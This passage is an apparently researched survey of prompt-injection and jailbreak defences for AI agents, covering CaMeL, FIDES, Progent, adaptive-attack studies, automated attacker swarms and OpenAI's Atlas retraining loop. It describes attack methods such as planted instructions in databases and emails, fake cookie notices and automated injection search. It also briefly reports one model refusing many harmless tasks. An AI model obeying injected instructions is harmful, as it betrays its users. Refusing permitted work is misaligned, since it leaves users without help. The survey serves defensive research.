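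An attacker could still try to corrupt the information that the program uses. For example, if the manager had asked the assistant to send the list to the address given in the email, the attacker could supply a false address. CaMeL therefore tags each piece of information. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes these tags as recording where the information came from and who may read it. A rule could then block private information from being sent to an address that came from an outsider's email.

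With suitable rules, the design worked fairly well on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated tasks in office work, banking, travel and Slack messaging. Using OpenAI's o3 model, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended assistant, and none of the attacks it was designed to stop succeeded. It used about 2.8 times as many tokens. These figures come from a summary in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026).

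### When assistants instruct each other

Companies increasingly divide work among several AI agents, with one agent giving instructions to the others. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found that this arrangement can defeat CaMeL even when every agent uses it.

In their demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applicants' details to be sent to a colleague on Slack. One agent fetched the details from a database in which the researchers had hidden an instruction. A coordinating agent summarised them and pasted the summary into its request to a third agent, which handled messages. The third agent's planning model treated the whole request as coming from its user. It wrote a program that sent the summary to the colleague and also emailed it to the attacker.

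The coordinating agent repeated the bookshop's original mistake by joining untrusted text to a command. The fix, multi-CaMeL, closely resembles a parameterised query. The coordinating agent has to send a fixed instruction, such as "send the recipient the attached content", and pass the content separately, where the next planning model can't read it. The interpreter enforces these rules, so security doesn't depend on the agent following them.

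Peters-Gill and colleagues then adapted AgentDojo for teams of agents and measured how much each version of CaMeL reduced performance. The first three columns of figures show the share of tasks completed without an attack.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% | 1.5% |
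| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% | 36.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% | 24.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% | 2.1% |

No attack succeeded against multi-CaMeL with any model. CaMeL also lowered the newest models' scores much less than those of GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, probably because the newest models are better at planning a whole task in advance. Fable 5's scores are low partly because it refused many harmless tasks, perhaps because they looked like a security test. On the 45 tasks without refusals, it completed 91% without CaMeL and 84% with either version of CaMeL.

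GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so with multi-CaMeL its users would have lost about a quarter of their completed tasks for no measured benefit. But the attacks were a fixed set that did not adapt to the model, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating the lack of successful attacks as general resistance. Each figure also comes from 949 attempted attacks, so even with no successes, the true rate could be as high as 0.4%. That is 400 times the one in 100,000 needed to deter the attacker in the earlier example. Tests of this size can't show that a model is secure against someone who can make thousands of cheap attempts. The case for CaMeL therefore rests mainly on its design, which limits what an attack can do even if the model is fooled.

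### What the guarantee leaves out

CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text can't add steps to the plan, but not that the quarantined model's output is accurate. The publisher's email could still cause that model to leave a rival's novels off the list, and Maria would receive a misleading message through approved steps. The CaMeL paper says explicitly that the system isn't meant to prevent this.

The interpreter's tags can also fail to show that a value depends on untrusted data. Suppose a program sets a note to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if an email mentions a refund. If the email doesn't mention one, the note keeps its trusted tag, even though it now reveals that the email didn't mention a refund. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) identifies this gap in CaMeL's tracking. The leak can be as small as a single yes or no, but Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that multi-CaMeL inherits the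 flaw and that it could undermine the separation they rely on. This is an ordinary software bug, and better tracking could fix it.

The boundary is weakest for assistants that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. A rule can easily distinguish sending an email from reading one, but in software terms every click is the same kind of action. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planning model has to prepare for every screen that might appear without seeing any. Its programs averaged 213 lines, compared with 52 for AgentDojo tasks.

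The paper reports that this design retained up to 57% of the performance of leading models when a task counted as complete if any of five attempts worked. On the first attempt, the figure was only 28%. The design used 1.88 times as many tokens, a fairly modest increase.

Foerster and colleagues also showed how to attack it. Many websites ask visitors to accept cookies, so the plans usually included a step to close such a notice. When the researchers disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice, the assistant clicked on it and went to the attacker's site. The attack triggered a step already in the plan, so the attacker did not need to add one. Checking the page's code and consulting a second model did not reliably stop attacks of this kind.

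### Tasks that need the boundary crossed

Websites could adopt parameterised queries without losing much, because few of them need to run a visitor's text as a database command. But people often want an assistant to act on what it reads. The bookshop's manager might ask it to go through the morning's email and deal with whatever the customers want, and a planning model can't write the program for that without seeing the email.

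In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), Costa, Köpf and colleagues tried to allow some of these tasks safely. Their system, FIDES, built at Microsoft, also hides untrusted text from the planning model, but lets the planning model ask the quarantined model narrow questions. For example, it might ask whether an email contains a meeting request and receive only a yes or a no. An attacker could make the answer wrong, but couldn't fit new instructions into it.

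With its security rules on, FIDES stopped every real attack in AgentDojo, while 152 succeeded against an ordinary assistant. Applying the rules to the ordinary assistant also stopped every one, but made it much less useful. The figures below show the tasks each system completed with GPT-4o when there was no attack.

| Tasks | Ordinary assistant | Ordinary assistant with rules | FIDES with rules |
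|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack | 93% | 20% | 48% |

FIDES usually recovered some, but far from all, of the performance lost to the rules. Its results on travel were weak mainly because GPT-4o had difficulty using hidden information correctly, and a stronger model narrowed the gap. The banking and Slack results are harder to improve with a stronger model, because in more than 40% of those tasks the right actions depend on what the assistant finds along the way.

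AgentDojo may make these designs look better than they are. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an assistant to change its plan partway through. It introduced 60 longer tasks that all require such changes and include helpful instructions from outsiders, such as a checkout page telling the customer to log in first. CaMeL and other defences that depend on an initial plan lost much of their usefulness on these tasks. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that none of the eight defences it tested on tasks that depend on context was trustworthy, useful and fast at once. Some defences that restrict an assistant's actions cost up to three times as much to run.

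The same tasks are the easiest to attack. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorted requests by how much the user specified. Attacks succeeded much more often when the user named no action and told the assistant to do whatever the material it was reading called for. In those cases, the attacker's instruction closely resembles what the user asked for.

The cure from web development therefore works for part of the problem. An assistant that sends a weekly report or pays a specified bill can follow a plan made in advance, and newer models lose less usefulness when they work this way. For open-ended tasks, nobody has yet shown a boundary that keeps attackers out and leaves the assistant nearly as useful as before.

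### Limiting the damage

A developer can still restrict the powers of an assistant that has to read untrusted text and decide what to do. This is the principle of least privilege, which means giving each part of a system only the access it needs. In a simple version that David C repeats from an online discussion between Willison and another programmer, a model that reads somebody's text should have no more power than that person. If the bookshop wouldn't let a stranger issue vouchers, it shouldn't let its assistant issue them while reading a stranger's email.

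This reduces *D*, the loss from each successful attack, in the earlier formula for expected loss, *N* × *p* × *D*. It works even against an attack nobody has seen, because the developer needs to know only what the assistant can do. But it again makes the assistant less useful. The Record quotes an acknowledgement from the same discussion that the rule would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

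Progent, another design, applies least privilege to each action. A model writes rules for the task, such as which tools the assistant may use and with what inputs, and ordinary software enforces them. Companies can add Progent to an existing assistant without rebuilding it. Its developers reported that it cut successful attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. When Narisetty and colleagues tried it with a small open model, successful attacks fell from 25.8% to 4.2%, but completed tasks also fell, from 45% to 27%, and the system called its model about 15 times as often. The researchers work for a company that builds security tools of this kind, which makes their report of these drawbacks more credible.

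Developers can also have the assistant ask the user to approve risky actions. That is reasonable for an occasional large payment. But if the assistant asks 50 times a day, the user will probably start approving requests without reading them, and an attacker needs only one careless approval.

These restrictions can also help defenders learn, because software that blocks an action can record what the assistant tried to do. David C advises companies to watch for failed actions, because attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works. A developer with these records is more likely to notice an attack early, which is the first condition for learning from deployment.

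### Why jailbreaks gain little

All of this assumes that the user's messages can be trusted. CaMeL takes its plan from the user's request, and Costa and colleagues state that they treat users' messages as trusted. This assumption can fail even for prompt injection, since a user may paste in a stranger's text without realising that it contains instructions. It fails completely for a jailbreak, because the user is the attacker.

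Treating the user's words as untrusted wouldn't help, since the assistant would then have no instructions to follow. The answer itself is also often harmful. When someone gets a model to explain how to make a weapon, the model needs no tools, so the software has no action to block.

Least privilege still helps when the secret or the power is outside the model, as with the bookshop's unpublished chapter or its vouchers. But a model that learned something dangerous in training has that knowledge in every conversation. Its developer can try to remove the knowledge, train the model to refuse, or check its inputs and outputs. Refusal training and checking both depend on recognising a harmful request however the user words it, a problem web developers avoid by using parameterised queries.

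## Laboratory tests of defences against attackers who adapt

Refusal training and filters have to recognise attacks that nobody has tried before, but developers often test them on collections of old attacks, which don't change in response to the defence. Since 2017, researchers have repeated many of these tests with attacks tailored to each defence, and most of the defences have failed.

### Fooling image classifiers

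This research began with image classifiers, which are programs that label images. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make such a program err. For example, an altered photo of a truck still looks like a truck to a person, but the classifier labels it an aeroplane. In a common test, the attacker can change each pixel's colour values, which run from 0 to 255, by at most 8.

Attackers find these changes by altering the image a little, checking whether the classifier has become less confident in the right answer, keeping the alterations that helped and repeating the process. Someone with a copy of the classifier can search much faster by calculating its gradient, which shows the alterations that will help most.

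Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten methods for spotting altered images. They considered a method broken if an attacker could evade it without making a photo look any different to a person. One detector caught 98.5% of altered pictures of digits when the attacker didn't know about it. When they tailored the attack to that detector, it succeeded every time, with alterations only about 10% larger. Under tailored attacks, five of the ten methods gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only with very simple images.

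Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference whose inventors had claimed they could withstand an attacker with full inside knowledge. Seven of the nine relied on disrupting the feedback that guides an attacker's search. The flaws were still there, and once the researchers found other ways to get feedback, they broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. Breaking a defence here meant making the classifier's accuracy on attacked images collapse. For four of the defences, used on their own, accuracy fell to 0%.

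The two defences that didn't disrupt the feedback both used adversarial training, which means training a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them. The better one still classified 47% of attacked images correctly.

By 2020 nearly all inventors of new defences were testing them against adaptive attacks, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-tested 13 recent defences and broke all of them, though no single attack worked on all 13. They counted a defence as broken if accuracy under attack fell well below the published figure, even if it stayed above zero. Most of the defences added no protection. Their inventors had often tested them with an attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without changing it to suit the new one.

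### What survived

Adversarial training has improved since then. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiled results for 186 adversarially trained image models. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten categories, the most robust model gets 75.3% of images right under attack, compared with 47% for the best defence that Athalye and colleagues tested. The attacks differ somewhat, so the comparison is rough.

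This robustness lowers accuracy on ordinary images. The same model gets 93.6% of them right, while the best model without adversarial training gets 99.5%. On ImageNet, a larger and more varied set of photos, 30 robust models average 73.1% on ordinary images and 46.7% under attack, even though the attacker can change each pixel only half as much. The best model without adversarial training reaches 91% on ordinary ImageNet images.

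An attacker can fool the most robust CIFAR-10 model on about a fifth of the images it would otherwise classify correctly. If the attacker's chances of success on different images are independent, an attacker who can choose among ten such images will fool the model on at least one of them about 89% of the time.

Some alternatives to adversarial training come with a proof that no change below a certain size will alter the classifier's answer. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that these certified defences take a lot of computing, and that the proofs typically don't cover every change too small for a person to see. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.6% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 for a network that behaves partly at random, but its test differs from the one behind Bunzel's figures.

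### Twelve defences for language models

In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, including two who had worked on the image studies, repeated the exercise for language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that people in the field had forgotten what they learned from images and gone back to testing defences on fixed lists of old attacks. The team chose 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection.

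| Kind of defence | How it works | Defences tested |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds text that reminds the model of its task or its limits | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO |
| Training | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign |
| Filtering | Screens text with a separate program | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor |
| Secret checks | Runs a hidden test that an injected instruction should disturb | Data Sentinel, MELON |

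For each defence, the team picked the attackers they thought most likely to beat it. They had three automated attackers, which all used feedback to guide their search. One used gradients, another learned from rewards, and the third had a language model rewrite its most promising attempts. They also recruited more than 500 people to compete for $20,000 in prizes.

Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, including 98% of the time against RPO and every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. Against MetaSecAlign, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Against Data Sentinel, the attacker redirected the model to the wrong task about as reliably as with no defence.

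The team tested most of the prompt-injection defences on 80 of AgentDojo's simulated office, travel and messaging scenarios. The table shows the share of scenarios in which an older, standard attack worked, and the share in which the automated search found one that worked within 800 tries. The Protect AI figures leave out some tasks, so they aren't quite comparable with the others.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: old attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro: adaptive search | GPT-5 Mini: old attack | GPT-5 Mini: adaptive search |
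|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

Successful searches were usually quick. Depending on the defence, the median number of tries ranged from 13 to 46 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 38 to 110 for GPT-5 Mini. PIGuard was the most effective defence with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks the assistant completed from 74% to 39%.

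The human contestants did better still. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69%. Much of that advantage came from having many contestants, since the best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%. Contestants could also watch the assistant's reasoning and actions as it worked, which a real attacker usually can't do.

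Most of the contestants' submissions failed. Against GPT-5 Mini protected by Prompt Sandwiching, only 0.2% to 0.3% worked. Even at 0.2% per attempt, 800 independent attempts would have about an 80% chance of at least one success.

Some defences may still have made attacks harder. With MELON in place, the share of submissions that worked against a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 11.1% to 0.4%. There was no such fall for GPT-5. Nasr and colleagues gave their automated attackers ample computing power and say they weren't trying to measure how hard each defence was to break. Their study is therefore strong evidence that these defences can fail, but it doesn't establish how much effort that takes.

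They also left out CaMeL and similar designs, because an attack can't succeed in most of these scenarios if the assistant commits to a plan before reading any untrusted text. So the results are evidence against defences that try to recognise attacks, but not against those that limit what a fooled model can do.

### Larger budgets

An attacker can also devote more resources to each attack. *May I have your Attention?* (Pandya, Labunets and colleagues, 2025) studied SecAlign, which trains a model to follow its user's instructions over any in the material it reads. Earlier automated attacks had almost never beaten it. The researchers measured the attacker's budget in tokens of extra text and compared an older search method with their own. The figures show the share of 40 test cases in which the attack worked.

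| Budget in tokens | Llama-3: older method | Llama-3: new method | Mistral: older method | Mistral: new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12.5% | 20% | 32.5% | 75% |
| 25 | 32.5% | 57.5% | 57.5% | 77.5% |
| 30 | 35% | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| 35 | 45% | 72.5% | 70% | 82.5% |

On Llama-3, the older method with 35 tokens did better than the new one with 20, so a larger budget can make up for a weaker method. The larger budgets also gave the attacker more choice about where to put the extra text, so length may not explain the whole rise.

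Pandya and colleagues point out that image attacks have a natural limit because people notice large changes, whereas a few more words hidden in a long web page are unlikely to attract attention. They therefore want researchers to report how well a defence works as the attacker's budget grows, instead of testing it at a single budget of their choosing. If a defence is strong, a large increase in the budget should raise the attack's success rate only slightly.

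### Stronger attackers

By the autumn of 2026, fewer than 1% of the prompt injection attacks that people had written for a large public contest worked against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind then tried a more capable attacker, made up of 16 AI agents in eight teams, which shared notes and could see one another's best attempts. Each agent had 20 tries, for a total of 320.

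They built 100 scenarios in which the attacker had to make an assistant take a specific action unrelated to its task, such as recording someone's blood pressure while booking a tutor. They measured the attack resistance rate, the share of scenarios in which the attacker never succeeds within the permitted number of tries. The table gives this rate for 150 tries, except in the last column.

| Model under attack | Attacker: Gemini 3.6 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 3.7 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 3.8 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon | Gemini 4 Argon, 320 tries |
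|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 13% | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 82% | 70% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 77% | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 100% | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 9% | 9% | 7% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 8% | 7% | 7% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 6% | 7% | 3% | 1% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon resisted the same attacker far better than the earlier Gemini models did. When each Gemini model attacked itself, resistance went from 17% to 82%, then 73%, then 87%, so defence seems to have improved at least as fast as attack. The comparison is rough because Argon isn't a Flash model.

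But a model can become less secure without changing. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted 73% of the time when it attacked itself, but only 34% when Gemini 4 Argon attacked it. A company that kept using the older model would have lost more than half its resistance once attackers got the newer one. If Google had tested Argon only with Flash models as attackers, Argon would have had a perfect score.

Argon also did better with more tries, breaking its own defences in 13 of the 100 scenarios within 150 tries and in 34 within 320. The search that Nasr and colleagues used had mostly stopped improving after 100 to 200 tries, so stronger attackers may also make better use of a large number of tries.

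These figures probably overstate the danger to Google's users, because the researchers switched off the filters that normally surround Gemini and chose harmless actions for the attacks to trigger, which a model has less reason to refuse. A smaller test on AgentDojo used GLM-5.3 as the attacker and had Google's extra defences switched on. In that test, a version of the swarm broke Gemini 3.6 Flash in only 6 of 80 scenarios, but it had just 25 tries in each.

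Developers can also make an attacker's search harder by withholding feedback. When a Gemini 3.8 Flash attacker could read Argon's reasoning, Argon's resistance fell from 100% to 92%.

### What a test on old attacks measures

Suppose the bookshop collects a thousand messages that have got its assistant to reveal an ending, blocks them all, and tests the assistant on the same thousand. It will get a perfect score, but that doesn't show whether a new wording would work. Training on old attacks is less crude than blocking a list of messages, but a test that reuses those attacks, or close variants of them, still mainly measures whether the defence has memorised them.

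Against GPT-5 Mini, for example, the old attack failed every time, with every defence and with none. It therefore couldn't show whether any defence helped, and anyone using only that attack would have thought all eight arrangements equally safe. The adaptive search succeeded in 47% to 81% of scenarios.

Old attacks are still worth keeping to check whether earlier fixes have stopped working and to get a fair idea of how well a model will resist people who copy jailbreaks from a forum.

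Athalye and colleagues point out that a defender has to show that no attack can succeed, because an attacker needs to find only one way past a defence. Adaptive tests can't show this, since a failed attack may only mean that the attacker wasn't good enough, as Argon's three perfect scores illustrate.

Learning through deployment requires that a fix cover more than the attack that led to it, and these studies are evidence that this condition isn't met. Most of the defences stopped the attacks their inventors had in mind and failed against others. But the researchers gave each defence only one round. A real developer could retrain the model on the new attacks, and none of these tests measured how much that would help.

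### Whether real attackers work this way

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that this kind of research has drifted away from practice. It argues that real attackers mostly use simple tactics, so the people who run company security haven't made these defences a priority. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same case about software that detects network intruders. It argues that outsiders don't have a copy of the detector and can't send it test messages, so they have no feedback to guide a search for ways past it.

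This is a strong objection to the image studies and to Pandya and colleagues' results, since both mostly assume an attacker with full inside knowledge. It is much weaker for chatbots, because anyone can send one a message and read the answer. Nasr and colleagues used gradients against only one of the 12 defences they tested. Their other automated attackers worked from what the systems returned, although that sometimes included a filter's confidence score, which a real attacker might not see. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that random trial and error could be enough for an attacker without gradients.

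Automation also reduces the skill needed for an adaptive attack. Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PIArena*, used a small, freely available language model to rewrite prompt injections whenever a defence stopped them. Averaged over 13 sets of tasks, the success rate against a defence called PISanitizer rose from 4% for a standard attack to 86%. Against PromptGuard it rose from 25% to 92%. SecAlign++, a later version of SecAlign, held the rate to 21% but lowered the model's score on ordinary tasks from 74% to 58%. Someone using a tool like this doesn't need to understand the defence, so real attackers could keep using simple tactics and still adapt.

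A criminal who can make money with a copied attack has no reason to search for a new one. If a patch stops the copied attack, searching becomes the obvious next step, and these experiments suggest that it will often work. Apruzzese and colleagues' observation may therefore describe what attackers do against weak defences but be a poor guide to what they would do against stronger ones.

Laboratory attackers also never lose their accounts, whereas a developer could suspend a real customer long before the 320th failed attempt. Suspending accounts is less effective against prompt injection, because the attacker can often test attacks on their own copy of the assistant and send the victim only one that works. It gives no protection when the attacker can download the model.

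These tests also don't show whether a successful attack would be profitable. An attacker who wants money may give up on a defence that takes thousands of tries to break. An experiment with a large budget and no need for profit is a fairly realistic model of attackers with other motives.

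## Experiments that train language models on the attacks already seen

None of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke was revised and tested again. Several experiments since 2024 have trained systems on successful attacks and tested whether this also stops new attacks.

### One example turned into a thousand

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, made the first detailed case for applying this approach to jailbreaks. They noted that attackers had broken even the best defences within hours of release. They proposed that developers watch for new jailbreaks and quickly block the whole family each one belongs to, instead of looking for a defence that resists everything.

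Their benchmark uses six published jailbreaking strategies. The researchers ran each strategy on 100 harmful requests to produce examples for the defender to learn from, and on another 100 to test what it had learned. They then ran a modified version of each strategy on a third set of 100 to imitate attackers who adjust to a new defence. The defender protects a chatbot with a guard, a separate language model that reads each incoming message and decides whether to block it.

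The defender may see as few as one successful example of each strategy. Another language model summarises how the example works and writes imitations of it for other harmful requests, making 1,000 attempts per strategy. In the most effective of the five methods tested, the defender then retrains the guard on these imitations and on harmless messages that it should let through.

With one example per strategy, retraining cut the success rate of familiar attacks by 99.6% and of modified versions by 93.6%, averaged over three chatbots. Much of this improvement came from the imitations. A guard retrained only on the observed examples let about 12% of all test attacks succeed, compared with 1.3% for one also retrained on the imitations. In a simpler method, a language model wrote rules that blocked particular patterns of text. These rules worked well against familiar attacks but much worse against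 modified ones, as we would expect of an instance fix.

Attackers can choose which version to use, so the lower figure matters more. Cutting the success rate by 93.6% means an attacker needs about 16 times as many attempts per success. Someone who used to succeed on every second attempt would now need about 31 attempts. At one cent per attempt, the cost of a success rises from two cents to about 31 cents.

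All five methods also made the system refuse more harmless messages. The retrained guard had the smallest increase, partly because the researchers adjusted how suspicious a message had to look before the guard blocked it. They measured these refusals on WildChat, a collection of real messages to ChatGPT from which automatic filters had removed inappropriate content. Those filters may also have removed many of the legitimate messages that look most like attacks, such as a nurse's question about overdoses. Peng and colleagues add that the guard had probably not been trained on WildChat before, so retraining may have made it better at recognising harmless messages from that collection in particular.

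This is good evidence that a fix can cover more than the attack that prompted it. But the modified attacks were all variants of the same six strategies, so the benchmark doesn't show how the fixes would handle a different one. The benchmark also assumes the developer can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards. Peng and colleagues warn that a fast response may not be enough where a single harmful answer could do great damage.

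### What attackers can do with the same examples

A developer that trains on what attackers send lets them write some of its training data. *Rapid Poison* (2026) found that attackers who tamper with these examples can make the retrained guard fail badly on a subject they choose.

Observed attacks can also spread. *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studies Tensor Trust, an online game in which people deploy defences, observe attacks and patch by hand. Each player writes instructions for a language model guarding an imaginary bank account, and tries to get other players' models to grant access to their accounts. Players can read every attack on their own account. The records analysed run from June 2023 to February 2024 and include 415,644 attacks on other players.

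Patching worked fairly well. When a victim returned to the game within a week of a break-in, they changed their defence 78% of the time. Afterwards, attacks from the same family (a group that shares much of its wording) succeeded 24.5 percentage points less often against that player, relative to other defenders. The improvement is therefore mainly against close copies.

Within a week, however, players had reused 10% of the attacks that beat them to attack somebody else. They had used only 0.03% of similar attacks that were circulating but had never reached them. In the analysis, 23% of successful hijackings used attacks that the attacker had first received as a target. These figures don't carry over directly to AI companies, because the game rewards attacking and its defences are written instructions rather than retrained models. But they do show how easily people can reuse attacks from a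 record they can see. A company that keeps its logs private avoids much of this problem.

### OpenAI's loop for its browser agent

A developer can also look for attacks itself instead of waiting for them. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company does this for Atlas, a browser in which ChatGPT can read web pages, click and type for the user.

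OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack the Atlas agent. The attacker drafts a prompt injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the agent on it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker revises the injection and tries again several times before settling on a final version. OpenAI then trains the agent to ignore the injections that worked, focusing on those that still do. OpenAI also uses the records to improve its monitoring, the safety instructions it gives the agent, and the software around the agent. When OpenAI sees outsiders using a new technique, it can add that technique to this process.

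According to OpenAI, the attacker found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human testing or in outside reports, and could lead the agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or hundreds of steps. In one demonstration, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead. By December 2025, all Atlas users had a version of the agent trained on the new attacks.

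OpenAI's attacker has an advantage over outsiders because it can read the agent's private reasoning. The same access helped the attacker in Google's tests. OpenAI also has far more computing power than most criminals.

OpenAI hopes to make attacks "increasingly difficult and costly", but concedes that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The aim is reasonable, but the post doesn't give the attacker's success rate, or the cost of an attack before or after retraining. It also leaves out whether later rounds took longer to find new attacks, and how many harmless tasks the retrained agent refuses. Without those figures, we can tell that OpenAI fixes the attacks it finds, but not whether new ones are getting harder to find.

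In July 2026, OpenAI did publish one figure for GPT-Red, a successor to this attacker. After training that included GPT-Red, the model GPT-5.6 Sol failed a sixth as often as GPT-5.5 on the company's hardest test of direct prompt injections. The Hacker News (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 was four months older and that GPT-Red learned by playing against a varied group of defending models that were learning at the same time. The improvement is substantial, though some of it may come from other differences between the two models.

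### When more attacks made a weaker defence

An automated attacker can produce thousands of successful attacks with little variety among them. OpenAI had earlier noticed that such attackers often repeat strategies they have already learned. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this repetition affects a model that learns from the attacks.

They used two existing tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, which both train a language model to write prompt injections by rewarding it for each one that works. They ran the tools against two small, freely available models, then retrained each model on each tool's successful attacks in two ways. In imitation training, the model learns to copy what it did on the same task when there was no injection. In reward training, the model attempts the user's task and earns a reward only if it finishes without obeying the injection.

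PISmith collected 7,132 successful injections against Qwen3-4B, and RL-Hammer collected 4,282. Their totals against Llama-8B were nearly equal, at 1,783 for PISmith and 1,671 for RL-Hammer. The researchers tested every retrained model on 40 AgentDojo tasks, using three kinds of attack that had not appeared in training. Two of these attacks adapted to the model over about 250 tries. The table shows how many of the 40 tasks the most successful of the three attacks hijacked. The last column is for the researchers' own tool.

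| Model and training | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reward | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-8B, reward | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-8B, imitation | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith found more attacks, but training on them gave the weaker defence in three of the four settings. With only 40 tasks, this isn't conclusive. Three of the four gaps between the older tools are only one or two tasks, and by a standard test, a gap as large as 11 against 19 would occur by chance about one time in ten. Still, the results are a good reason not to use the number of attacks found to predict how much safer a model will become.

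He and colleagues think the tools were rewording a few techniques. Once such a tool finds a technique that works, it can keep earning rewards by reusing it. Both tools include some incentive to vary their attacks, but it is based on differences in text, so a tool can satisfy it by changing words or adding irrelevant sentences. Training a model on thousands of these rewordings may then fix only one weakness.

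To check this, the researchers had a language model describe how each successful injection worked, then used a statistical method to reduce the descriptions to a short list of basic techniques. They scored how well that list explained a set of attacks from other sources, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a tool keeps discovering techniques that other attackers use, its score should rise as it finds more successful injections. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama-8B, while PISmith's stagnated or fell after the early rounds.

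PIPETTE's attacker earns an extra reward for new techniques:

*S* × (1 − *E*)

*S* is 1 if the attack worked and 0 if it didn't, and *E* is how fully the techniques already on the list explain the attack. A successful rewording of a familiar technique gets almost no extra reward, because *E* is close to 1. Old techniques stay on the list, so the attacker can't gain by returning to one later. PIPETTE's score reached about 0.60 on Qwen3-4B and 0.77 on Llama-8B, and its attacks produced the strongest defence in all four settings.

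PIPETTE also collected the most attacks, 8,299 against Qwen3-4B and 2,112 against Llama-8B, so variety and quantity rose together. Quantity is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since PIPETTE collected only 16% more attacks against Qwen3-4B than PISmith did, but reward training on them reduced the hijacked tasks from 19 to 8. He and colleagues caution that nobody has checked the language model's scores against human judgement, and they don't claim that lack of variety was the only cause.

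More varied training also helps attackers. *PISmith* (2026) found that training the attack tool on more varied tasks raised the share of its first attempts that beat MetaSecAlign from 87% to 99%.

### Changing the target of training

He and colleagues collected attacks on each original model and retrained it once. They didn't attack the retrained model to find new weaknesses and train it again. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) came closer to a repeated cycle by attacking the latest version of the model at every training step.

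For each of 19,157 training examples, an attacking model proposes eight injections, the model being trained responds to them, and a judging model scores how close each one came to succeeding. The attacker uses the scores to improve its proposals over 30 rounds, and the model being trained then learns from the best of the 240 attempts. For Llama-8B, this took about 4.6 million trial attacks and 18 hours on 16 powerful processors, which is a large expense for a university but a modest one for a leading AI company.

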